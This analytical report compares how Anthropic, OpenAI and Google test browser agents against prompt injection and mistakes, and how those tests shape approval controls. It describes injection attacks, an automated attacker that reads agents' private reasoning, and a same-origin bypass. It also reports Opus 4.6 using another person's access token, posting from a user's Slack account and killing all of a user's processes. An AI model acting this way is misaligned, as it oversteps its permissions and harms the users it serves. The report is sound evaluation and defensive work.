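Two models can rank differently depending on whether the attack success rate is calculated over all planted attacks or only those each model encountered. In the August results, Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks because it often took a route that never led to the malicious text, but the attacks it did encounter succeeded at the highest rate of any model. A rate calculated over all planted attacks would have made it look safer by treating attacks it missed by luck as attacks it resisted.

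The success rate also depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per environment. In July, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, but 81 of the 129 environments (63%) had at least one success. For Opus 5, the rates were 3.7% per attempt and 8.5% per environment. The per-attempt rate describes the average attack, but the per-environment rate is more relevant to someone worried about a persistent attacker.

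Anthropic also changed how it decided whether an attack had succeeded. The AI model that graded the November 2025 results was no longer available by August 2026, so Anthropic replaced it with a more capable grading system and a manual review of successful attacks. The new method mistakes fewer harmless responses for successful attacks, which alone could lower a measured success rate. The July and September tests instead used a program inside each environment to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

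The model's settings also changed. Anthropic ran the November test without extended thinking. It turned thinking on in August because users of Fable 5 cannot turn it off. It set effort, which controls how much work the model puts into a task, to medium in August and high in September.

As a result, the same model scored differently from month to month. Opus 5 without safeguards scored 3.70% in July, 3.8% in August and 2.09% in September. The gap was wider between Mythos 5, which scored 29.7% in July, and Fable 5, which scored 6.04% in September. These are two versions of one underlying model with different safeguards. The different attacks and Fable 5's fallbacks may explain the wider gap, but Anthropic did not say.

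Comparisons within one test are much more reliable. Opus 5 resisted the July attacks far better than Opus 4.8 did, and auto mode stopped nearly all the attacks that succeeded against the models. The comparison between the two models could still be biased if red-teamers developed the July attacks against Opus 4.7, as they did the September ones. Those attacks may then have worked unusually well against Opus 4.8, its close successor.

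Anthropic's current safety advice makes two tests easy to confuse. It gives a rate of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8 and attributes it to testing that "combines known effective attack techniques". That wording describes the automated attacker of November 2025, but the number matches the result against professional red-teamers, who succeeded once in 1,290 attempts (0.078%).

### Comparisons with other companies' models

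A shared benchmark avoids some of these problems because it tests every company's models with the same attacks. By 2026, Claude models were scoring close to the maximum on Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark. In its system cards, Anthropic replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers.

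Participants in public competitions wrote the attacks, and Gray Swan kept those that worked across many models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The September version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
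| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Anthropic reported that the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and that most others had rates between 24% and 53%. The July version of the test had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The success rates after 15 attempts were 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

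Opus 5's figure rose from 2.0% to 4.8% in about five weeks. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks and had begun running the models with the classifiers that trigger fallbacks. The lead over other companies' models remained after these changes, so it is more believable than any single percentage.

These comparisons still call for some caution because Anthropic published them itself, and other companies' models were tested through their public services, which may or may not have included extra safeguards. Models that contestants had attacked directly also tend to score worse, because the contestants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic marked one such result as not comparable in July and left these models out in September.

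The benchmark also has no browser scenarios. It covers coding, using software tools and operating a computer screen. Screen operation is the closest of these to browsing, and Fable 5.1 did worst on it. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time there, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tools.

### From asking first to automatic approval

The extension's permission rules changed at the same time as the attack tests. In the pilot, the agent skipped routine approvals only if users had opted in.

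By March 2026 users could approve a whole task at once. In a mode called "Ask before acting", the agent drew up a plan that listed the websites it would visit and the approach it would take. According to Anthropic's help pages, after the user approved the plan, the agent could carry out the "entire workflow independently", stopping only for certain high-risk actions or if it needed to go outside the plan. Users could also schedule tasks to run daily, weekly or monthly.

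At the beginning of August 2026, Anthropic's permissions guide listed three modes and named none of them as the default:

- "Manually approve", the new name for "Ask before acting".
- "Automatically approve", in which the approval classifier checks each action. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the agent goes back to asking before each step.
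- "Skip all approvals", formerly "Act without asking", in which the agent does not pause and nothing checks its actions.

By 30 August, the guide listed "Automatically approve" as the default in the extension's new side panel, which runs on Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent product. Some business customers still had the older panel. Someone who installed the extension and kept the default settings would now see far fewer approval requests than a user of the pilot's default mode.

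In the new panel's manual mode, by contrast, the agent no longer offers a plan for approval and instead asks before each action. The user can allow that action, allow everything on the website, or decline. Anthropic's guide did not explain the change. Users who liked to approve one plan and then let the agent work now have to choose between many more questions and almost none, which probably makes the automatic mode more attractive.

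The rules for particular actions followed no single direction.

| Action | Pilot, August 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps on a permitted site | Step-by-step approval available; autonomous mode was an opt-in | Automatic approval by default in the new panel | Looser |
| Opening a financial site | Blocked | Allowed after the user agrees | Looser |
| Making a purchase | Allowed after confirmation | Prohibited | Stricter |
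| Permanently deleting emails or files | Not among the published examples | Allowed after explicit permission | Looser than in August 2026 |

eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* recorded the original rules on financial sites and purchases at the launch. The rule on deletion changed much later. The guide prohibited permanent deletion in every mode at the end of August 2026, but by 12 November Anthropic had moved it to the list of actions that need explicit permission. Under the new rule, the agent in the invoice example would no longer have to refuse to delete the folder of contracts. It would have to ask.

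Loosening this rule is notable because emails were deleted in the pilot's tests. Anthropic published no rate or explanation with the change, but it may have found that people wanted help clearing their inboxes.

The written rules also conflict in places. The guide says that the agent does not pause for approval in "Skip all approvals" mode, but also that it needs explicit permission in every mode for deletions and some other actions. It allows the agent to enter sensitive information with permission, while Anthropic's separate safety advice lists "inputting sensitive data" as prohibited. An outsider cannot tell from these documents which rules the software enforces and which depend on the model's judgement.

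### Lower attack rates as a reason for fewer approvals

Anthropic published a stronger link between its tests and its permission controls for the general release than for the pilot, though it made the control looser. It gave measured rates, named the approval classifier and wrote that its classifiers "make it possible for Claude to safely take more autonomous actions". It also said that its defences as a whole "give us the confidence" to release the extension to all paying users.

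The order of events fits this account. On 24 July, Anthropic published a rate of 0% for Opus 5 with auto mode, and by 30 August automatic approval had become the default. Unlike the pilot's tests, which bypassed the ordinary approvals, the 2026 tests included the control that users would have.

The models alone were not safe enough to justify automatic approval. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 obeyed 3.8% of the attacks that reached it. Anthropic relied on the lower rate measured with the probes and classifier switched on. It had replaced one permission control, a person who approves actions, with another, a model that approves them, and the attack tests supported this change because they included that model.

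The browser results do not show how much the classifier contributed. Anthropic compared models without safeguards to models with both the probes and the classifier, and published no browser result for current probes alone. In the September coding test with the older Shade attacker, probes alone lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 2.68% to 0.39%. If they work as well in the browser, the classifier may have had only a few attacks left to stop. It would still be useful, because a second layer matters most when the first one fails, as the November 2025 probes did against newer attacks.

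Like the pilot's tests, these tests also leave out the users whose approvals the classifier replaced. The rates for auto mode therefore don't show whether those users had been catching most attacks or almost none. Anthropic advises users to supervise the agent closely, or go back to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

The larger gap concerns overreach. Anthropic reduced a human check that could stop an overreaching agent as well as a hijacked one. The classifier might also stop both, but the browser evidence Anthropic published covers only hijacking, since every rate in the release announcement comes from a test with an attacker.

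## Attack tests and controls in OpenAI's and Google's browser agents

OpenAI's system card for Operator, published in January 2025, gave a measured prompt-injection rate for the browser agent, separate error rates for one of its safeguards, and a list of controls. Anthropic first published injection rates for a browser agent seven months later. In March 2026 VentureBeat nevertheless described prompt injection as "a known risk that no one quantified" until Anthropic broke its rates down by type of agent.

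### Operator's 31 scenarios

OpenAI collected 31 scenarios in which a program could check whether Operator had obeyed a planted instruction. Without mitigations, the agent obeyed 62% of the time. Prompting alone lowered this rate to 47%, and the final model's rate was 23%.

Each scenario had worked against some older version of the model, so a high starting rate is no surprise. The set shows whether OpenAI had fixed known weaknesses, not how often a new attack would succeed. It is also small. If 23% stands for seven scenarios out of 31, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 40%. (No whole number of scenarios gives 62% or 47%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs.)

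OpenAI did not regard every scenario as a real danger. It reviewed the results by hand and found only one truly concerning failure left in the final model, which a separate monitor caught.

In OpenAI's example of a defeated attack, an email addressed to Operator tells it to open a link and fill in a survey. Operator tells the user about the email and asks whether to go ahead. This is much better than obeying silently, but the user could still approve the request.

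### A monitor that pauses the agent

The monitor checks Operator's screen for suspected prompt injections. When it finds one, it pauses the agent and shows the user a request for permission to continue.

OpenAI tested Operator's prompt-injection monitor on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions. The monitor caught 76 of them, a recall of 99%, and the one it missed was a borderline case that had not worked on Operator. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300.

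At a rate of one in 300 screens, the chance of a false alarm grows over a task because an agent goes through many screens. If false alarms were independent, a task with 30 screens would have about a 10% chance of at least one. False alarms would also outnumber real ones, because most screens contain no attack. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every attack it caught, and a user who had dismissed that many harmless warnings might well dismiss the next one.

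OpenAI reported that the monitor's recall rose from 79% to 99% in one day, after a red-teaming session turned up new attacks. This shows how quickly OpenAI can update the monitor. But if the 77 attempts include the attacks that prompted the update, the 99% partly measures how well the monitor handles attacks its developers had just seen. The earlier 79% may be a better guide to its performance against new attacks.

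Even so, the monitor comes closer to a complete published link between a test result and a control than anything in the Claude for Chrome pilot. OpenAI gave a rate for the agent, named a feature that stops it and asks the user, and measured that feature's misses and false alarms. The link is incomplete because OpenAI wrote that it added the monitor "on top of the model mitigations" but did not say that the 23% rate was the reason.

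### Watch mode

Operator also had a watch mode for websites where a mistake could do more damage, such as email services. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after coming back.

Watch mode ensures that someone is there to notice if the agent starts forwarding the wrong emails. It doesn't rely on detecting attacks, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising one. But the person may not be paying attention, or may not understand what the agent is doing quickly enough to stop it.

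OpenAI introduced watch mode and action confirmations to protect against the agent's own mistakes, whose rate it had measured separately. It added that they also serve as "speed bumps for potential attackers". Attack tests were therefore a secondary reason for these controls in OpenAI's published account.

External red-teamers from 20 countries found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Operator that led to further mitigations, but they avoided tasks that could cause real harm, so their findings might not have covered the worst cases. OpenAI therefore released Operator to a limited group first, much as Anthropic later did with its extension.

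### ChatGPT agent and its two extra restrictions

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports four injection tests of the new agent. The percentages below are the share of cases in which the model resisted the injection, so higher is better. By then, Operator had run on two models, GPT-4o and o3.

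| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator on o3 | Operator on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | – | – |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The agent did best on artificially generated examples. It did worse on the visual-browser tests, which used scenarios from red-teaming, especially when the attacker wanted data. It failed a third of the cases in which it had to retrieve the data first. On both data-theft tests, it did worse than Operator on o3. It also had access to more of the user's data than Operator did, and more ways to send it out.

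These tests covered only the model. OpenAI listed the product's other defences by the risk they addressed, with confirmations and watch mode under both injections and mistakes. Watch mode had become somewhat stricter, staying on for the rest of the task once the agent entered a sensitive site such as a bank or mailbox.

Two restrictions appear only under injections:

- The terminal could send only requests to download images or certain datasets, such as official government data. An attacker who hijacked the agent would find it harder to send stolen files through the terminal.
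- OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user from earlier conversations. An injection could not extract memories that the agent did not have.

Unlike confirmations, these two restrictions don't depend on the user making a good decision. They are the clearest early example of OpenAI limiting an agent solely because of attacks.

The defences are less closely tied to the measured attack rates. OpenAI said it used more defences because the agent can access several tools at once, which could make an injection more harmful. That reasoning would apply at almost any attack success rate above zero. The reported tests covered the browsers but not the terminal or memory. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit both restrictions, but it set no attack rate at which it would lift them.

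### Atlas and the logged-out mode

In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post mostly referred readers to the July system card. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, then described the defences in a long public statement.

The main new control was a logged-out mode, in which the agent can browse and act but has no access to the user's accounts. This removes the authority that makes a browser agent a confused deputy. A malicious page can still mislead the agent, but it can't use the agent to reach the user's mailbox. The drawback is that the agent can't do anything that requires signing in. It couldn't archive the invoices in the earlier example, because they are in the user's online drive.

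Stuckey recommended the logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison thought the logged-out mode "very smart" but objected that users would have to decide when it was safe to leave it. Willison also tried to trigger watch mode on GitHub and an online bank, but Atlas kept working on both after Willison switched to another application. This trial by one person on two sites shows that a control that a company lists may not appear where a user would expect it, but it doesn't show how often watch mode failed.

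### An automated attacker

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a language model that OpenAI had trained to attack the Atlas agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would respond and returns the agent's actions and private reasoning. The attacker then revises the injection, repeating the process for several rounds before it chooses a final version. OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks.

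OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read the agent's private reasoning. It found attacks that took tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming. In one attack, a user with a malicious email in their inbox asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

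Atlas is supposed to ask before it sends an email. OpenAI did not say in its account of the attack whether the agent had asked, or why a confirmation had not prevented the resignation.

In response to the attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the new version to all Atlas users. It named no new permission control and did not report attack success rates from before or after the update. It advised users to stay logged out where possible and to read confirmation requests carefully.

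### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6

OpenAI again published numbers in its system cards, though not always for browsing. The card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, has a single injection score, according to VentureBeat. It covers known attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email. The model resisted 96.3% of these attacks, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

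In July 2026 OpenAI introduced a stronger automated attacker called GPT-Red. In a test against the older model GPT-5.1, it found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and its successors, and also used GPT-Red to test them.

The table shows how often GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which are planted in outside content, succeeded. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI updated its results for the smaller GPT-6 Sol in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The figure for GPT-6 Sol comes from Cross's news report, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

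| Model | Published | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August 2026 | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 2.87% |

GPT-6 Astra was about 18 times harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure. GPT-6 Sol barely improved on the older generation, so a user who switches from Astra to a smaller model may lose most of the gain without noticing.

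Part of Astra's improvement may be specific to GPT-Red, because OpenAI trained Astra to resist that attacker. In a test with Gray Swan's competition attacks, with 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker's success rate fell from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% against Astra. This is still a large improvement, but it is threefold rather than the eighteenfold measured with GPT-Red. Some of that difference comes from counting 15 attempts together.

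The 8.5% rate is for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. It is not a rate for browsing, and neither are Anthropic's results on a nearly identical set of attacks (1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5). OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next generation of models, on 17 November.

### Dots and a change to the confirmation rules

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and browsers. A dot reads new emails and messages without being asked, so it can encounter an attack while its user is asleep.

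OpenAI tested dots against GPT-Red in two ways. In one test, each of 100 dots received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the other, GPT-Red worked on one email at a time and revised it after each failure. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 chains of revisions, and none succeeded. GPT-Red knew the rules for when a dot must ask its user, which made the tests harder to pass.

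Zero successes in 100 chains is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The mass-email test may also have been easier for the agent than it looks, because a third of the messages in the inbox were attacks, which could make an agent more suspicious than a single attack among hundreds of ordinary messages would.

Human red-teamers, who often posed as co-workers or online services, found that dots sometimes mishandled sensitive information or did not ask for confirmation when they should have. OpenAI then changed the confirmation rules and repeated some of the tests. The changes fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, even when the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

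This is the clearest case in which OpenAI reported that attack tests changed a permission control. It described a weakness, a change to the rules and a second test, but not how often the human attacks succeeded before the change or how many scenarios it repeated. The zero rates come from the automated tests, and OpenAI did not state whether it ran those before or after changing the rules.

The rules are also instructions to the model, and software doesn't enforce them. OpenAI acknowledged that some attacks still worked but said they usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive requests or advanced techniques.

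### Google's design for Chrome

Parker's December 2025 post on Chrome describes the controls on Google's agent in more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic described theirs, but it reports no test results. The invoice task shows how these controls work together.

1. **Chrome decides which sites the agent may use.** A gating function, which never receives untrusted web content, checks which sites are relevant to the user's request. The design has a set of sites the agent may only read and a set on which it may also click and type. For the invoices, the drive would belong in the writable set. An advertisement embedded in the page would be in neither, so the model would not receive its content.
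2. **A planning model chooses the next action.** This model reads the page, so a malicious invoice could mislead it. Google trains it on known attacks and marks web content in ways that steer the model towards the user's instructions. A classifier also checks each page for injections while the planner works.
3. **A critic checks the action.** This separate model receives a description of the proposed action but no raw page content, and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It should reject "delete the folder Contracts" when the user asked only to archive invoices. The planner then tries another plan, or hands control back to the user after repeated failures.
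4. **Chrome asks the user about sensitive steps.** The agent needs approval before it opens a site on a fixed list that includes banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages.

The critic is an approval classifier, so it could stop overreach as well as hijacking. Its main strength against attackers is its isolation, which keeps white text in an invoice from reaching it directly. But isolation also leaves it with less information. If a user asks the agent to pay a supplier and a malicious page gives the wrong account number, the payment still matches the user's request, and a critic that never reads the invoice may be unable to detect the error. The user would then have to catch it when confirming the payment.

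Google's controls differ in how an attacker could defeat them. Parker describes the check for sensitive sites as deterministic, meaning that ordinary software compares the address with a list, so no wording on a page can change the result. Chrome also runs a fixed check on web addresses that the model writes, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. The pause before a purchase can fail because it depends partly on a model classifying the step as sensitive.

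Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. At launch, Chrome therefore restricted where the agent could act more than what it could read.

### Google's unpublished attack rates

Google measures how often attacks succeed. Parker describes an automated system that builds malicious test sites. It starts from attacks by security researchers and uses language models to create variations. The system concentrates on attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements and social media posts, and on those that could do lasting harm, such as stealing credentials. The attack success rate gives engineers "immediate feedback" on each change they make.

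Google says attack rates shape Chrome's defences, but Parker gave no figure. Neither did Berschadski (2026) in *Future Mode Part 2*, an August 2026 Google post that again describes the critic, the site limits and the automated tests. Google's statement is evidence that it uses such tests, but outsiders can't check which results led to which changes in the controls.

Anthropic's 9.2% figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash does not apply to Chrome's agent, because the test did not include the critic or the site limits, the controls Google presents as its main additions.

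### An outside test of seven browsers

Independent researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether an AI agent preserves the same-origin policy, one part of these designs. Their paper, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, covers seven browsers and extensions tested in January and February 2026, including Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome.

In several products, a malicious page could use the agent to take content from another site if an injection succeeded. The two researchers demonstrated this on Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the conditions for the same attack, but the researchers did not carry it out on them. They concluded that the same-origin policy in such products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

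When the boundary between sites depends on a model, a low attack success rate matters more than it would in a well-separated system. If the model resists 99% of attacks, a persistent attacker still has a way through that did not exist before.

The result for Chrome is surprising at first, since Google had announced two months earlier that its agent would not receive content from unrelated sites, but a published design does not prove how a product behaves at a given time. The simpler first version did not track the read-only set, which may explain the result. The finding also may not apply equally to every feature of Chrome with Gemini.

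Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised particular caution with Claude for Chrome, because an extension can do more to a page than the other agents, including running its own code there. They found stronger security in Brave, Edge and Firefox, whose agents could do less. Their study compares what the agents can access and reports no attack success rates, so it doesn't show which product an attacker would hijack most often. The companies may have changed their products since.

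The researchers called the responses from Google, Microsoft and Brave thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by April. OpenAI's reason reflects a disagreement about what counts as a flaw. Excessive access is already a problem if a company expects some injections to succeed, but it matters only once someone gets past the model if the company relies on the model to resist them.

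### What each company lets outsiders check

The companies differ less in their lists of controls than in what they publish about them.

| Product | Published injection rate | Main controls against injection | Did the tests include the controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 23% on 31 scenarios | Monitor, watch mode, confirmations | OpenAI tested the monitor separately |
| ChatGPT agent | 0.5% to 33% on four tests | Watch mode, confirmations, terminal limits, no memory | No, only the model |
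| Atlas | None in OpenAI's December 2025 post | Logged-out mode, watch mode, confirmations | No published rate |
| Dots | 0 of 2,638 revised attacks | Confirmation rules | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | 0% to 0.3% for recent models | Probes, approval classifier | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | None in Google's two posts | Critic, site limits, confirmations | No published rate |

Anthropic's results for its extension are the most useful for judging a browser agent as people use it, because they cover browsing and compare the model with and without automatic safeguards. OpenAI has published injection rates for longer, but its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 results mostly describe models across many kinds of task, so they don't show how Atlas compares with Claude in Chrome.

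Google's critic and injection classifier are models that can make mistakes, and Google has not published their error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often they miss attacks or block harmless actions. The missing rates matter less for a rule that keeps the agent off a site. Such a rule works the same way however persuasive the attack is, so outsiders can judge much of its value from the design. The same is true of the logged-out mode and the lack of memory in OpenAI's products.

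## Tests of mistakes and overreach with no attacker

Seven months before the Claude for Chrome pilot, OpenAI tested its browser agent Operator on ordinary tasks with no attacker, counted the mistakes, and named action confirmations as its main response. This appears to be the earliest published link between a test of a browser agent and a permission control. Later tests, mostly Anthropic's, looked for overreach as well as mistakes, but were usually followed by more training, advice on prompting or closer monitoring rather than permission controls.

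### Operator's 100 ordinary tasks

OpenAI gave Operator 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. It ran the model without any mitigations to get a baseline. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI described the other five as irreversible to some degree, or possibly severe:

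- Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- In two cases, it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

These rates are rough because the test was small. The 95% confidence intervals are about 8% to 21% for all errors and about 2% to 11% for the serious ones. OpenAI also had to guess how people would use Operator because it had not yet launched.

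OpenAI wrote that, given these baseline rates, it aimed to reduce the risk "primarily through confirmations", and said they cut the risk by about 90%. In one of its examples, a user tells Operator to delete every email with a certain label. Operator selects the emails, then asks whether to go ahead.

This link passes four of the five tests set out at the start. OpenAI published a rate, shipped a named control, cited the rate as a reason for the control and measured the control's effect. The fifth test is whether the control would have changed with the rate. That is unknown because OpenAI reported no new count of ordinary mistakes when it replaced Operator's model in May 2025 or launched ChatGPT agent in July.

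It is also unclear whether OpenAI settled on confirmations before or after it counted the 13 errors. It decided which actions needed approval by considering how much harm each could do and how easily a user could undo it. Its example is an agent that buys the wrong pair of shoes. OpenAI didn't need an error rate to see that an agent should ask before it pays for shoes, so the confirmations may have come first. In that case, the count would have shown how much they were needed.

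### How often the agent asks

A confirmation can prevent a mistake only if the agent asks for it. OpenAI tested how often Operator asked, using 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

When OpenAI moved Operator from GPT-4o to o3, it trained the new version on extra examples of when to ask and when to refuse. OpenAI (2025) reported 94% recall on the same test. It later reported 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, but also gave new figures for both versions of Operator.

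| Agent | Recall as first published | Recall in the July 2025 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator on GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator on o3 | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

ChatGPT agent scored three points below its predecessor in the first column, but only about one point below in the second, which is the fairer comparison. With 607 tasks, chance alone could move a score by two points in either direction, so the three agents were probably about equally good at asking. OpenAI also called the 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors.

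ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions (such as who can open a shared document) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. The confirmations it missed were therefore mostly for less important actions, so the average understates the protection against the worst mistakes.

Users would also want to know how often an agent asks for confirmation unnecessarily, which recall doesn't measure. An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall but would be unusable. OpenAI gave a false-alarm rate for Operator's injection monitor, but not for its confirmations.

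OpenAI intended Operator to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes decisions outright, rather than ask the user to confirm them. In a test with artificially generated examples, it refused 94% of such tasks. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while Operator on o3 refused 98%. If an agent failed to refuse a transfer, it would probably still have asked the user to confirm it.

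OpenAI also checked whether the agents would reveal private data by accident. It reviewed nine scenarios by hand for Operator on o3 and found little remaining risk. ChatGPT agent passed all eight of its manual tests. Eight passes are weak evidence, since an agent that fails 30% of such tests would still pass all eight about 6% of the time.

### How many serious errors remain

Operator's two results can be combined into a rough estimate of how many serious errors still reach the user. Without confirmations, there were 5 per 100 tasks. A confirmation prevents an error if the agent asks and the user then notices the problem, so the number left per 100 tasks is

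*5 × (1 − recall × share of shown errors that the user catches).*

With a recall of 92% and a user who catches everything, the rate is 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 serious errors per 100 tasks, or one in 250 tasks. This result depends heavily on how much the user catches.

| Share of shown errors the user catches | Serious errors left per 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 0% | 5.0 |

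If a user catches half of the errors, raising recall from 92% to 100% would lower the remainder only from 2.7 to 2.5. Helping that user catch 90% of the errors, with recall still at 92%, would lower it to 0.9. OpenAI published several figures for recall but none for how often users catch errors, although the users' catch rate probably has more room to improve.

OpenAI did not explain how it got the 90% reduction. If it started from the 92% recall, it must have assumed that users catch about 98% of the errors they see. If it instead reran the 100 prompts with confirmations on, someone had to play the user, and a tester who knows that the agent may be wrong is likely to read more carefully than an ordinary user.

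Some of the five errors would be easier to catch than others. The user can see a wrong recipient if the confirmation displays the address. A wrong date for a medication reminder looks as plausible as the right one, so the user would have to remember the prescription to spot it.

The estimate also assumes that the agent asks for confirmation as reliably when it is making a mistake as when it isn't, which may be too generous. An agent that badly misreads a page may not realise that its next click sends an email, so the same misreading could cause both the mistake and the failure to ask.

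### Is a mistake different from overreach?

Most of Operator's serious errors look like mistakes, in which the agent does the kind of thing the user wanted but gets a detail wrong, such as sending an email to the wrong person. An agent overreaches when it does a kind of thing the user did not ask for, even if it does it perfectly.

Anthropic described a case of overreach in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. An employee asked the model to open a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on GitHub, but the model was not signed in. Instead of asking the employee to sign in, it searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it.

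The case of the email labels is harder to classify because OpenAI's short description could describe either a mistake or overreach. If the user asked Operator to remove one label and it selected too many emails, it made a mistake. If the user asked it to tidy the inbox and it treated the labels as clutter, it overreached.

The academic benchmark *Overeager Coding Agents* avoids this problem because its scoring doesn't depend on what the agent understood. It would count both the misaddressed email and the borrowed token as overeager. This makes scoring easier, but the resulting rate combines errors that a more capable model would stop making with behaviour that might get worse as models become more capable.

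Anthropic's interpretability researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos 5, released in June 2026, during reckless and destructive actions. Anthropic reported that the model was aware that the actions were "transgressive while it engages in them", which would mean they were not mistakes in the ordinary sense.

The difference between mistakes and overreach matters for permission controls. Operator's confirmations covered 20 categories of action that OpenAI had anticipated. Mistakes tend to happen within such categories because they are failed attempts at common tasks, while overreach often involves an action nobody listed, such as borrowing a colleague's token. The confirmations also depended on the model deciding to ask. A model that tends to act without permission may be poor at judging when it needs permission, so this kind of control is weakest against overreach.

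Some unrequested initiative is harmless. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking Claude Fable 5 to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar. Willison left the computer and returned to find the agent opening windows in Firefox and then Safari to investigate, although nobody had told it to use a browser. Willison watched "in fascination". Another user might have been alarmed, and a benchmark would need a rule for deciding which reaction was right.

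### Opus 4.6 in internal use and coding tests

Anthropic gave its staff early versions of Opus 4.6 and collected hundreds of observations. It also ran a monitor, based on an older model, over about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code, its coding agent. Besides the borrowed GitHub token, staff reported these cases:

- The model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the computer and used it to post a question in a public channel from the user's account.
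- It thought a process it had started was broken, and shut down every process the user had running on that system.
- It destroyed a user's existing changes while working in a code repository.

These cases occurred during real work, so they aren't artefacts of an unusual test. But Anthropic described them only as occasional, and without a rate readers can't tell whether the next model did better.

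For a more systematic measure, Anthropic built more than 100 realistic coding scenarios. Some tempted the agent to overwrite a colleague's work or delete data in bulk, and others gave it a simple task in a messy codebase. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each attempt from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including whether the agent avoided destructive actions and followed instructions. Opus 4.6 was more cautious than its predecessor on this test, and more likely to check before running a risky command and to warn users that their instructions would cause data loss.

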